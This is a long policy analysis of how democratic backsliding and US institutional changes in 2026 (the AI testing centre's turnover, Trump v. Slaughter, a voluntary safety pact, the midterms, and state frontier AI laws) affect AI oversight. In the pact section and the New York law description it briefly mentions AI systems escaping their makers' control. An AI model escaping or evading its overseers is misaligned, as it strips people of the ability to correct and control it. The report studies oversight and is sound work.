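The cases show that a government can weaken a regulator as democracy declines, but researchers chose most of them because something had gone wrong. The book by Bauer and colleagues also mainly covers populist governments, so it can't show how often regulators weaken under others.

Ibáñez and Bello-Gómez followed 85 countries from 1996 to 2022, using V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index. Rutgers SPAA's *When Democracy Weakens, Fair Government Follows* (2026) summarises their results. Backsliding was associated with less merit-based hiring and less impartial decisions by officials. The largest losses came early, as mild erosion turned into deeper decline. Political competition helped sustain merit-based hiring, while citizens' participation helped sustain impartiality.

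If the finding about timing is right, the United States, which V-Dem still counted as a liberal democracy in 2024, is now in the period when its civil service is most at risk. Because V-Dem publishes after a delay, a forecaster would also have little time to act on a warning.

The summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which a forecaster needs. A drop of 0.1 in a democracy score might make the loss of a regulator twice as likely or only slightly more likely. Hiring on merit is also only indirectly related to regulation. *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment* (Kolvani and Nistotskaya, 2025) notes that merit hiring is associated with better government performance, but that researchers have rarely studied why.

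*Digging deeper into state-democracy nexus* (2023) covers more than 160 countries since the Second World War and finds strong support for the idea that an active civil society is a precondition for an impartial bureaucracy. That matters because governments repress civil society in 30 of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues list as autocratizing. But the paper also describes the wider research on democracy and the state as inconclusive about which affects the other and whether the effect is positive or negative.

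There is good evidence that weak bureaucracies also contribute to democratic decline. *Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown* examines democracies from 1903 to 2010 and finds that economic crises are less likely to end a democracy with a competent and autonomous bureaucracy. A weakening civil service could therefore be an early sign of democratic decline instead of a result of it. If so, forecasters would have reason to worry about regulators before a country's democracy score falls.

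### Measures of state capacity

Measures of the state itself might give a more direct warning than democracy scores. V-Dem divides state capacity into coercive capacity, the ability to hold territory and deploy force, and administrative capacity, which includes merit-based recruitment, impartial policy and predictable law enforcement. *State First* (2020) similarly distinguishes state capacity from bureaucratic quality. Administrative capacity matters far more for AI oversight.

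In its closest item, V-Dem asks experts whether public officials are rigorous and impartial, meaning that they follow the law and treat similar cases alike. Experts answer on a scale from 0 (arbitrary or biased administration is rampant) to 4 (it is very limited). The question is about officials who handle ordinary people's cases, so it excludes engineers who test AI models.

V-Dem also uses the item to calculate its score for equality before the law, which is part of the Liberal Democracy Index. A researcher who compares the index with the item is therefore partly comparing the item with itself, and will find some correlation even if democratic decline has no effect on officials.

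Two of the World Bank's six governance indicators, which combine many surveys and expert ratings, sound relevant. "Government effectiveness" covers the quality of public services and the civil service. "Regulatory quality" covers perceptions of whether a government can make and carry out sound rules that help the private sector develop. A country's regulatory quality score could therefore fall if it adopts strict AI rules that companies dislike, or rise if it repeals them.

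The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman used a statistical model to estimate state capacity from 21 indicators, including tax collection and the quality of administration. Their index covers 1960 to 2015, which makes it useful for comparing countries over decades, but it ends before any AI overseer existed.

Records of single events are more specific. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook v.7* (2025) describes 22,507 events in 152 countries between 2000 and 2023. One category covers weakened civil services and integrity institutions, such as anti-corruption bodies. Coders separate threats and verbal attacks from changes that have taken effect, so researchers could count how often attacks on an agency led to damage. The dataset also includes countries that were not backsliding, which are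 necessary for a fair comparison. However, the events come from Freedom House reports and students' case studies, which are unlikely to mention a small technical office.

| Measure | How quickly it registers a change | What it could reveal about an AI testing centre |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's item on impartial officials | Yearly, published the following March | Almost nothing, since the question is about other officials |
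| World Bank governance indicators | Yearly, published after the year ends | Little, and strict rules might lower the score |
| Hanson and Sigman's index | Data end in 2015 | Nothing current |
| Democratic Erosion Consortium's events | Dated by month, but data end in 2023 | A closure or purge, if someone reported it |

National averages are unlikely to reflect the failure of a small agency. If a country has 2 million officials and its AI testing centre employs 200, the centre makes up 0.01% of the workforce, and all of its staff could resign without visibly changing a score for the whole civil service.

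### Weak regulation in healthy democracies

Stable democracies often choose weaker regulation without their elections or courts deteriorating first. Before the 2008 financial crisis, British ministers promoted "light-touch" rules for banks, partly because London was competing with New York. In the United States, Ronald Reagan wanted a smaller government, and most civil servants complied with his reforms, according to research that Bauer and colleagues cite.

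Brazil also weakened its forest law years before Bolsonaro took office. Strict enforcement had helped cut deforestation to a record low by 2012, and farmers had to leave embargoed land idle. Rural interest groups persuaded Congress to revise the forest code that year. The new law granted amnesty for 58% of the illegal clearing done before 2008. Nunes and colleagues estimate that it suspended 11,400 fines worth $1.07 billion.

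A low democracy score isn't enough to predict weak rules. In 2021, China fined the technology company Alibaba more than 18 billion yuan for abusing its market power.

Even if democratic decline is linked to weak regulation, it could be a poor warning sign. Suppose 20 of 100 overseers are in declining democracies and 80 are in stable ones, and each year 10% of those in declining democracies and 6% of those in stable ones lose a function. The risk is two-thirds higher in the declining democracies. But the stable ones would have about five losses a year and the declining ones two, so a forecaster who watched only declining democracies would miss most of the losses.

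The health of a democracy may matter more for repairing a regulator than for preventing the initial damage. When Reagan's first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Anne Gorsuch, withheld documents about toxic waste in 1982, the House of Representatives held her in contempt. She resigned within months, and Reagan brought back the agency's respected first director. Brazilian voters removed Bolsonaro in 2022, and enforcement recovered. If a government has weakened its parliament and courts and tilted elections in its favour, there are fewer ways to restore a damaged regulator.

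### Regulatory capture

A regulator can also fail through *regulatory capture*, in which it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can use it to keep out competitors. So capture can lead to strict rules as well as lenient ones. For example, a costly licensing system could suit the largest AI companies if it kept smaller rivals out.

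Weak enforcement alone does not prove capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a stricter test in 2014. An investigator has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and worked for that change.

Brazil's forest code meets the last two conditions fairly easily, since the amnesty benefited landowners and rural groups had campaigned for it. The first condition is harder to meet, because an elected Congress passed the law and its supporters could say that the public interest included farmers' livelihoods. People who disagree about how much regulation is right will often disagree about whether an agency is captured.

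Other problems can look like capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials may over-enforce rules to avoid blame, or pursue well-known companies for publicity while neglecting less visible harms. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that in the United States only some groups can take part effectively when agencies write rules, and that those groups resist reforms that would reduce their influence. Procedures then accumulate, and agencies lose capacity even if nobody breaks the law.

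Capture also differs from the political favouritism alleged in Hungary. A captured regulator is likely to be lenient to the industry's main companies whatever their politics, while a regulator that practises favouritism is lenient to companies that support the government and harsh to its critics. Hungarian civil society groups allege that the competition authority opened cartel investigations into firms owned by a critic of Orbán's party, which would fit favouritism better than capture.

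That kind of favouritism may eventually show up in democracy scores, because a government that punishes critics through its regulators is likely to pressure courts and the press too. Regulatory capture may never show up in them, because elections, courts and parliament can work properly while a regulator hires from industry, relies on companies for technical advice and softens its findings.

AI overseers are especially vulnerable to capture because the companies they oversee employ most of the specialists and control access to the models. Where access is voluntary, a company could respond to a critical report by refusing to let the testing centre examine its next model. The best evidence of capture would come from records of where officials worked before and after their time in office, whom they met, and how draft findings changed after companies saw them.

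## How fragile is federal AI oversight in the United States?

The body that tests advanced AI models for the US government is a small centre in the Commerce Department. Between them, two administrations created it, renamed it twice and replaced its leaders without Congress passing a law about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has a firmer legal basis and real power over companies. But the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may dismiss the FTC's leaders for any reason.

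### Federal bodies and their legal basis

Some parts of federal AI oversight are much easier to remove than others. Abolishing an agency that Congress created normally takes another act of Congress, but a president can cancel an executive order in a day, and companies can leave a voluntary agreement at any time.

| Body or arrangement | Part in AI oversight | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigates and sues companies that deceive consumers or suppress competition | Statute |
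| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develops technical standards and houses the testing centre | Statute |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the testing centre | Tests advanced models | Commerce Department decision, with yearly funding from Congress |
| White House science office and National Cyber Director | Advise the president and help run CAISSI | Statute for the offices, an invitation from the Commerce Secretary for their role at CAISSI |
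| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy | Presidential decision |
| Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Check the AI systems they use themselves | Statute for the agencies, a presidential memorandum for their AI rules |
| Review of new models before release | Lets the government test models that companies submit | Executive order, voluntary for companies |
| Safety pact of September 2026 | Commits companies to police themselves | Voluntary agreement |

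Of these bodies, only the FTC has a general power to investigate AI companies and take them to court, but it has no specific duty to look for dangerous models. If a company openly admits that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company may not have deceived anyone, and the FTC might have no case.

CAISI looks for such dangers, but it can't order a company to do anything. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a slimmed-down executive order that asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require it. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* calls the federal framework voluntary for companies and mandatory for agencies. Officials may therefore have to run a testing programme that any company can decline to join.

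The national security agencies both buy AI and oversee it. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum telling them to adopt AI faster while making sure that the systems they use are robust, steerable and controllable, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An agency under orders to adopt a technology quickly may be reluctant to report faults in it. These checks also apply only to systems the government uses, so they could miss a model that the military never buys.

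### The testing centre since 2023

The centre has had three names in three years, and three people led it between April and July 2026.

- November 2023: The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, to be housed at NIST. Leading companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it.
- June 2025: The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
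- April 2026: The administration hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall, an adviser in the Commerce Department, replaced him.
- July 2026: Fall resigned after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.
- August 2026: Members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.
- October 2026: The centre now had its third name, CAISSI. A news website reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House.
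- November 2026: The news agency Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre still had no permanent head and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office.

Some of this turnover was expected, according to a Commerce Department official who said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). But the department also expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and almost 16 weeks later it had not done so. Raman has had to lead the centre while running all of NIST.

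The director's dismissal in April is harder to discount. No statute fixed his term, so the centre's legal status did not protect him. Any successor will know how quickly the job can end, and so has a reason to clear awkward findings with politicians before publishing them. As at Turkey's central bank, the dismissal may be a better guide to the centre's independence than the law is.

The halt in publication has done the most to keep outsiders from judging the centre's work, because they can't tell whether it is testing as many models as before or has softened its conclusions. The centre could have a legitimate reason to withhold details of how a model helped to plan an attack, since they could help an attacker, but that wouldn't explain why it couldn't name the models it had tested or summarise the results. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated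 Press.

The reports about the White House's role rely on different anonymous sources. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an article by The Information, a technology news website, in which a White House official confirmed the plan to move the three officials and gave a reason for it. A senior Commerce Department official said that six months earlier, which would be around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Associated Press relied on two former government officials, who described an informal arrangement. The sources differ on how formal the change is, but all describe the White House gaining more control.

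### Money, staff and a bill to protect the centre

The centre receives $10 million a year, while its British counterpart has about eight times as much. I have found no reliable public count of the US centre's staff, though the Associated Press calls it tiny and reports departures. As a rough upper limit, $10 million would employ 40 specialists if each costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, leaving nothing for computers.

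On 25 June 2026, the science committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to provide the money in its yearly budget laws.

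The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little for the centre's proposed duties. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more funding but did not want a dispute over it to endanger the bill.

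After committee approval, the bill would still need to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature to become law. If that doesn't happen before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte is also working on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal status with pre-emption of many state AI laws, which could make agreement harder.

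A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not guarantee its survival. The administration dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID in 2025 even though Congress had recognised it in law. Roll Call's account of the bill also mentions no protection for the centre's director and no duty to publish. If the law lacked both, the government could comply with it fully while the centre published nothing.

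### Trump v. Slaughter and the end of protected commissioners

For much of the last century, Congress protected many regulators by letting the president remove their leaders only for a stated reason, such as neglect of duty. Lawyers call this *for-cause* protection. The Supreme Court upheld it for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work resembled lawmaking and judging more than carrying out the law.

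In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court suspended that decision while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026, it ruled against her six to three.

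The majority's argument in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president.
2. Officials who use that power do so as the president's assistants.
3. The president can answer for their work only if he can remove them.
4. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues in federal court. It enforces about 80 statutes in all, so it uses executive power.
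5. The president must therefore be able to remove its commissioners at will.

The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution has no provision on removing officials and that the founders disagreed about it more than the majority admitted. They added that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out both sides and concludes that the president can probably now fire the leaders of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

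The FTC has kept all its powers over companies, but a president who dislikes an investigation of an AI company can now dismiss the commissioners who support it. The president could also push the agency to investigate a critic's company, as officials allegedly did in Hungary. A president who wanted strict AI enforcement could use the same control to get it. The ruling therefore makes the FTC's conduct depend more on who is president and less on commissioners, whose seven-year terms are longer than a president's.

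The ruling was also a late sign of lost independence. Trump had fired the two commissioners 15 months earlier and had removed dozens of officials from independent commissions since returning to office, so a forecaster watching only court rulings would have missed most of that loss.

### What the ruling means for a future AI regulator

The head of the testing centre never had for-cause protection, so *Slaughter* did not directly weaken the centre. The ruling's larger effect is on any new regulator Congress might create. If Congress set up an AI commission that could license models, demand documents and fine companies, it probably could not protect the commissioners from being dismissed without cause.

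Congress might be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tested models and published the results, because the Court left open whether leaders of agencies that use no executive power can be protected from removal. But such a body would probably have to rely on companies to give it access voluntarily. The Court said an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", and that would seem to include forcing a company to hand over its model. Congress may therefore have to choose between an AI overseer with power over companies and one with protected leaders.

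The justices also left open what happens to lower-ranking officials. The Court had previously let Congress restrict the removal of some officials appointed by the head of a department. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may call those decisions into question, along with the job protections of ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. If courts read it that way, both the engineers who test AI models and their director would lose job protection.

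Congress still has indirect ways to limit presidential control. It could require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, or set a minimum number of members who must be present before the agency can act. It could also require a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the other party must agree. These rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting, which would be a serious problem if a dangerous model were about to be released.

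### Why a Federal Reserve governor kept her job

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had previously fired a governor in the bank's 111 years, according to *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

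Cook won 5–4 on narrow grounds. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove them only for cause. The majority held that this protection entitles a governor to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that Cook had not properly received either. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify her removal. She can stay in office while the lower courts examine those questions.

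The majority also ruled that the Federal Reserve's protection is constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve is the successor to two earlier national banks. The first Congress created one whose directors did not answer to the president, and the second bank had similar independence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and thought the question needed more than a few paragraphs.

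The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the case as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents in future cases. An AI regulator would have trouble finding one because it has no eighteenth-century predecessor. The practical argument for central bank independence, that politicians are tempted to sacrifice long-term stability for short-term popularity, could apply to AI safety too, but the Court relied on the history of the banks.

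### Fewer watchdogs and fewer staff

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. If a politician pressed the testing centre to change a finding, an inspector general would be one of the few people able to demand the drafts and emails.

In January 2025, Trump dismissed inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors. The law therefore protected them much less than it protected Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, who kept her job while she sued. The inspectors who replaced them know that their predecessors were dismissed unlawfully and not reinstated.

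More than 300,000 of roughly 2.4 million civilian employees left the federal workforce in 2025, and new recruits replaced some of them. The number of AI specialists who left can't be worked out from that total. The government could even have gained specialists, since it can cut thousands of clerks while hiring engineers. The departures matter for AI oversight mostly because an agency that oversees AI depends on people at other agencies, such as lawyers, procurement officers and biological weapons specialists. Measuring the damage would require data on how many AI testers left, how experienced they were and where they went to work.

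The president's own advisers have changed too. Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House's main AI advisers, announced his departure around the time of the national security memorandum. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left in March as "AI czar", an informal post coordinating AI policy, and Trump named his successor in October.

### The safety pact

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted leading AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety accord. He also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That definition could determine which systems a rule covers if Congress or an agency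 later adopts it.

The pact followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. CAISSI would be the obvious body to do this, but it has little money and depends on the companies for access.

A voluntary promise can still have some effect. The government is a large customer and could stop buying from a company that breaks its promise. The FTC might also be able to sue a company for deception if it breaks a specific safety promise it made to the public. Both remedies depend on the administration wanting to act and on someone discovering the breach, which a company that monitors its own compliance is unlikely to report.

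### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the pact, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump also made his second AI czar. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are to advise from outside the government.

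Clayton said the force would report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. It will also cover how the government handles disclosures of security breaches and recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers.

The force will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Reports of its launch mention no staff, budget or legal powers of its own, and its leading members all have other demanding jobs, so it probably doesn't count as an AI overseer.

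The force could still be influential, because its members control agencies that do have powers. For example, Ferguson could bring the FTC's lawyers into a national response to an AI accident. But his work for the force may conflict with his work at the FTC, since the force's charter requires it to plan for AI threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". An FTC chairman whom the president can fire at will would struggle to bring a case that the force considered overregulation.

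The charter does at least mention capture, which suggests that its drafters recognised the problem. Consulting AI companies is sensible because they know the most about their models, but the force could publish records of those meetings to guard against capture.

### The case for presidential control

Presidential control of regulators has a serious democratic defence. Voters elect the president, but not FTC commissioners or the director of a testing centre. If an independent agency makes a bad decision about AI, the president can blame the agency, which can point to its independence. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that removable officials stay accountable to the president "and the President to the people". It also doubted that independence produces government by neutral experts, because independent agencies often come under the influence of Congress instead.

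This argument is strongest for decisions about values, such as how much economic growth to give up for safety, because an elected government has a better claim to make them than engineers do. The argument is weaker for factual findings. Whether a model can break into a power company's network doesn't depend on who won the election, and a president has an obvious interest in hiding an embarrassing answer.

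Accountability also requires information, because voters can punish a president for ignoring a danger only if they learn about it. The centre's lack of public reporting therefore weakens the democratic case for political control of the centre. A government could keep political control over rules while guaranteeing the publication of test results, with sensitive details removed. *Slaughter* does not appear to prevent Congress from requiring that.

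A second argument is practical. The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The Associated Press similarly reports that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Senior officials can overlook even excellent reports from a small office deep inside a department. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one large developer doesn't seem to prefer a weak tester.

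So far, there is little sign of these benefits. White House officials may have begun helping to run the centre around April. Over the next seven months, two directors left, publication halted and no increase in funding was reported. This period isn't a fair test of the funding argument, because Congress sets budgets yearly and had already settled the amount for 2026. Better evidence of the benefits would be a larger budget request for the centre, a permanent director and a published finding that embarrassed a company close to the president.

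### Capacity, will and independence in late 2026

The centre's *capacity* was low from the start, so decay alone does not explain its present weakness. It has never had a large budget or a legal right to examine models. Staff departures have probably weakened it further, but without staff figures outsiders cannot tell whether it has passed the threshold of losing a third of its people in a year. Capacity is also the element most likely to improve. Twenty million dollars would double the budget, and the committee's unanimous vote suggests that both parties would support more money.

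The administration's will to oversee AI is mixed. It has kept the centre open, asked companies to submit models, obtained a safety pact and ordered a report on risks. But all of its requests to companies are voluntary, and Clayton has rejected a coordinated slowdown in AI development, telling an interviewer that no American should think it a good strategy. The administration seems willing to learn about the dangers but much less willing to require companies to address them. That could change quickly after a serious accident or Clayton's report, since so much of the policy rests on presidential decisions.

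The clearest losses are in *independence*. The halt in publication meets the test for a lost function, whatever the reason. The dismissal in April arguably meets it too, though the director had no fixed term. If there is still no permanent director on 20 January 2027, the post will have been vacant for six months, which is another cut-off. The centre could get ten times its current budget and be established in statute without regaining any of this independence.

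## Can Congress and the states make up for a weak federal overseer?

Congress can demand the test results that CAISI, the federal testing centre, has stopped publishing. States can fine AI companies, while the centre can only ask companies to cooperate. Congress and the states can therefore make up for much of the federal government's lack of will, but not much of its lack of capacity, because none of them has a comparable centre for testing advanced models.

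### Congressional scrutiny on paper and in practice

V-Dem asks its experts how likely anyone would be to investigate a misbehaving executive, on a scale from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 4 (certain or nearly certain). Nord and colleagues report that the American score for "executive oversight" fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and the score for whether the legislature investigates in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3. V-Dem's usual threshold for a substantial decline is 0.5.

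Nord and colleagues present both items as measures of Congress, but in V-Dem's codebook the first covers bodies other than the legislature, such as a comptroller general or an ombudsman. Its steeper fall may therefore reflect the dismissal of inspectors general more than changes in Congress. An election can change who runs committees within weeks, but it doesn't bring back dismissed inspectors. Nord and colleagues also conclude that Congress is now unlikely to investigate the executive. That is harsher than their score of 2.3 suggests, since it is slightly above the middle of the scale.

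The scores cover every subject, so it helps to set them beside things Congress did that anyone can count.

| Act | Record | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Dozens on AI in both chambers by September 2026 | Most bills never become law |
| Letters | Hundreds from Democratic committee leaders in 2026, on all subjects | The minority party can't compel an answer |
| Interviews and hearings | Three on the chipmaker Nvidia, planned for 1–3 December 2026 | The Commerce Secretary is no longer a witness |
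| Laws | 49 on all subjects in 2025 | None set safety duties for developers of advanced AI |

The count of bills comes from *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) and includes bills to help the industry grow. Bills and letters take little effort to produce, so a high count is weak evidence of scrutiny.

The Nvidia inquiry is better evidence. In November 2026, the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive while lawmakers were examining its compliance with limits on chip exports. Its board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists several Republicans who demanded to know what that input was. Three Republican-led House committees kept their scheduled interview with Huang, but the Senate Banking Committee dropped Commerce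 Secretary Howard Lutnick from its hearing. His department enforces the export limits and houses the testing centre.

So a Republican Congress scrutinised a Republican administration over AI chips, at least when national security was at stake and the party had just lost an election. V-Dem's scores for 2025 could not have reflected this scrutiny.

### The midterms and the money

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, counts 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Democrats won despite the aggressively redrawn districts and threats against election workers that CIVICUS Lens' *USA* (2026) had described the day before the vote. Brazil's forest inspectors also recovered after an election, but that election replaced the president,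 whereas the US president stays in office.

AI was a prominent issue, but it probably didn't decide the election. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Both can be true, since a voter may care about AI and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

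Opposition to data centres is also a poor guide to support for AI oversight. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, often over power bills, but blocking a data centre does not show whether a model is dangerous. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a similar warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton that labs can move data centres to other states or countries, and that Congress never passed meaningful rules for social media despite years of debate after 2016.

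*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political groups focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the campaign by 6 November. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

- **Leading the Future**, the main network on the industry's side, raised $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman. It lost all three competitive general-election races it entered and finished with more than $20 million unspent.
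- **Public First**, a network that wants binding safety rules, drew on $40 million that Anthropic gave to its non-profit arm. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost.
- **Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together**, which want to make AI companies' money politically toxic, campaigned against ten candidates between them. All ten lost.

Gage cautions that most of those ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the money may have made little difference. Public First's results support this, because its candidates did well or badly according to their party. Legislators may still become less afraid of the industry's money, whatever effect it had.

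The labels also hide a risk of regulatory capture. Anthropic, one of the companies that stricter rules would bind, was also a major funder of the campaign for them. It may sincerely want the rules, but George Stigler's argument that regulation can keep out smaller rivals applies to safety rules too.

### What Congress can do without the president's signature

On election night, Trump posted a single word, "VETO", according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone votes and the Democrats stay united, they would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, so the Democrats would need five Republicans there.

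A veto can't stop an investigation, though. From 3 January 2027, once their committees have organised and adopted rules, Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. They can already send letters asking agencies and companies to preserve records. WilmerHale expects them to ask what model evaluations CAISSI is running, and how staff and leadership changes have affected its capacity and independence.

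Committees can also publish what they receive. If the centre has written up tests and kept them from the public, a committee could release the findings with the dangerous details removed. This would largely make up for the centre no longer publishing them, and it requires no new law.

The administration can still resist congressional investigations. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Justice Department argued in a memo that Congress may have no right to some presidential communications with private parties. Conversations between the White House and AI companies about safety tests might fall into that category. If an official ignores a subpoena, a civil case can take years, and a criminal contempt case depends on the same Justice Department. In 1982, the department declined to prosecute Anne Gorsuch, who later resigned under political pressure.

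*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) notes that the new majorities can also use budgets and appointments. The Senate can refuse to confirm a new FTC commissioner, but the head of CAISSI doesn't need Senate confirmation. Congress could make the centre's yearly funding conditional on publishing its results. Trump could veto that spending bill, but this would hold up money for every other agency in it. However, the money may not arrive even if Congress approves it. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected funds that Congress had already approved.

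Congress can demand technical answers more easily than it can judge them. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it scientific advice, in 1995, so a committee that obtains a 200-page evaluation of a model may need outside experts to judge whether the tests were sound. Many of those experts have worked for the companies concerned.

### The state laws on frontier AI

California passed the first American law on *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and New York followed three months later. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

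| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
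| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a separate office for registration and reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including writing a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's definition of such a risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

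According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

These laws make companies' promises enforceable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 requires what the major developers already say they do. Enforcement still matters because the White House's safety pact of September 2026 also consists of promises, with no stated penalty for breaking them. But the laws' fines are small for large developers. For one with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

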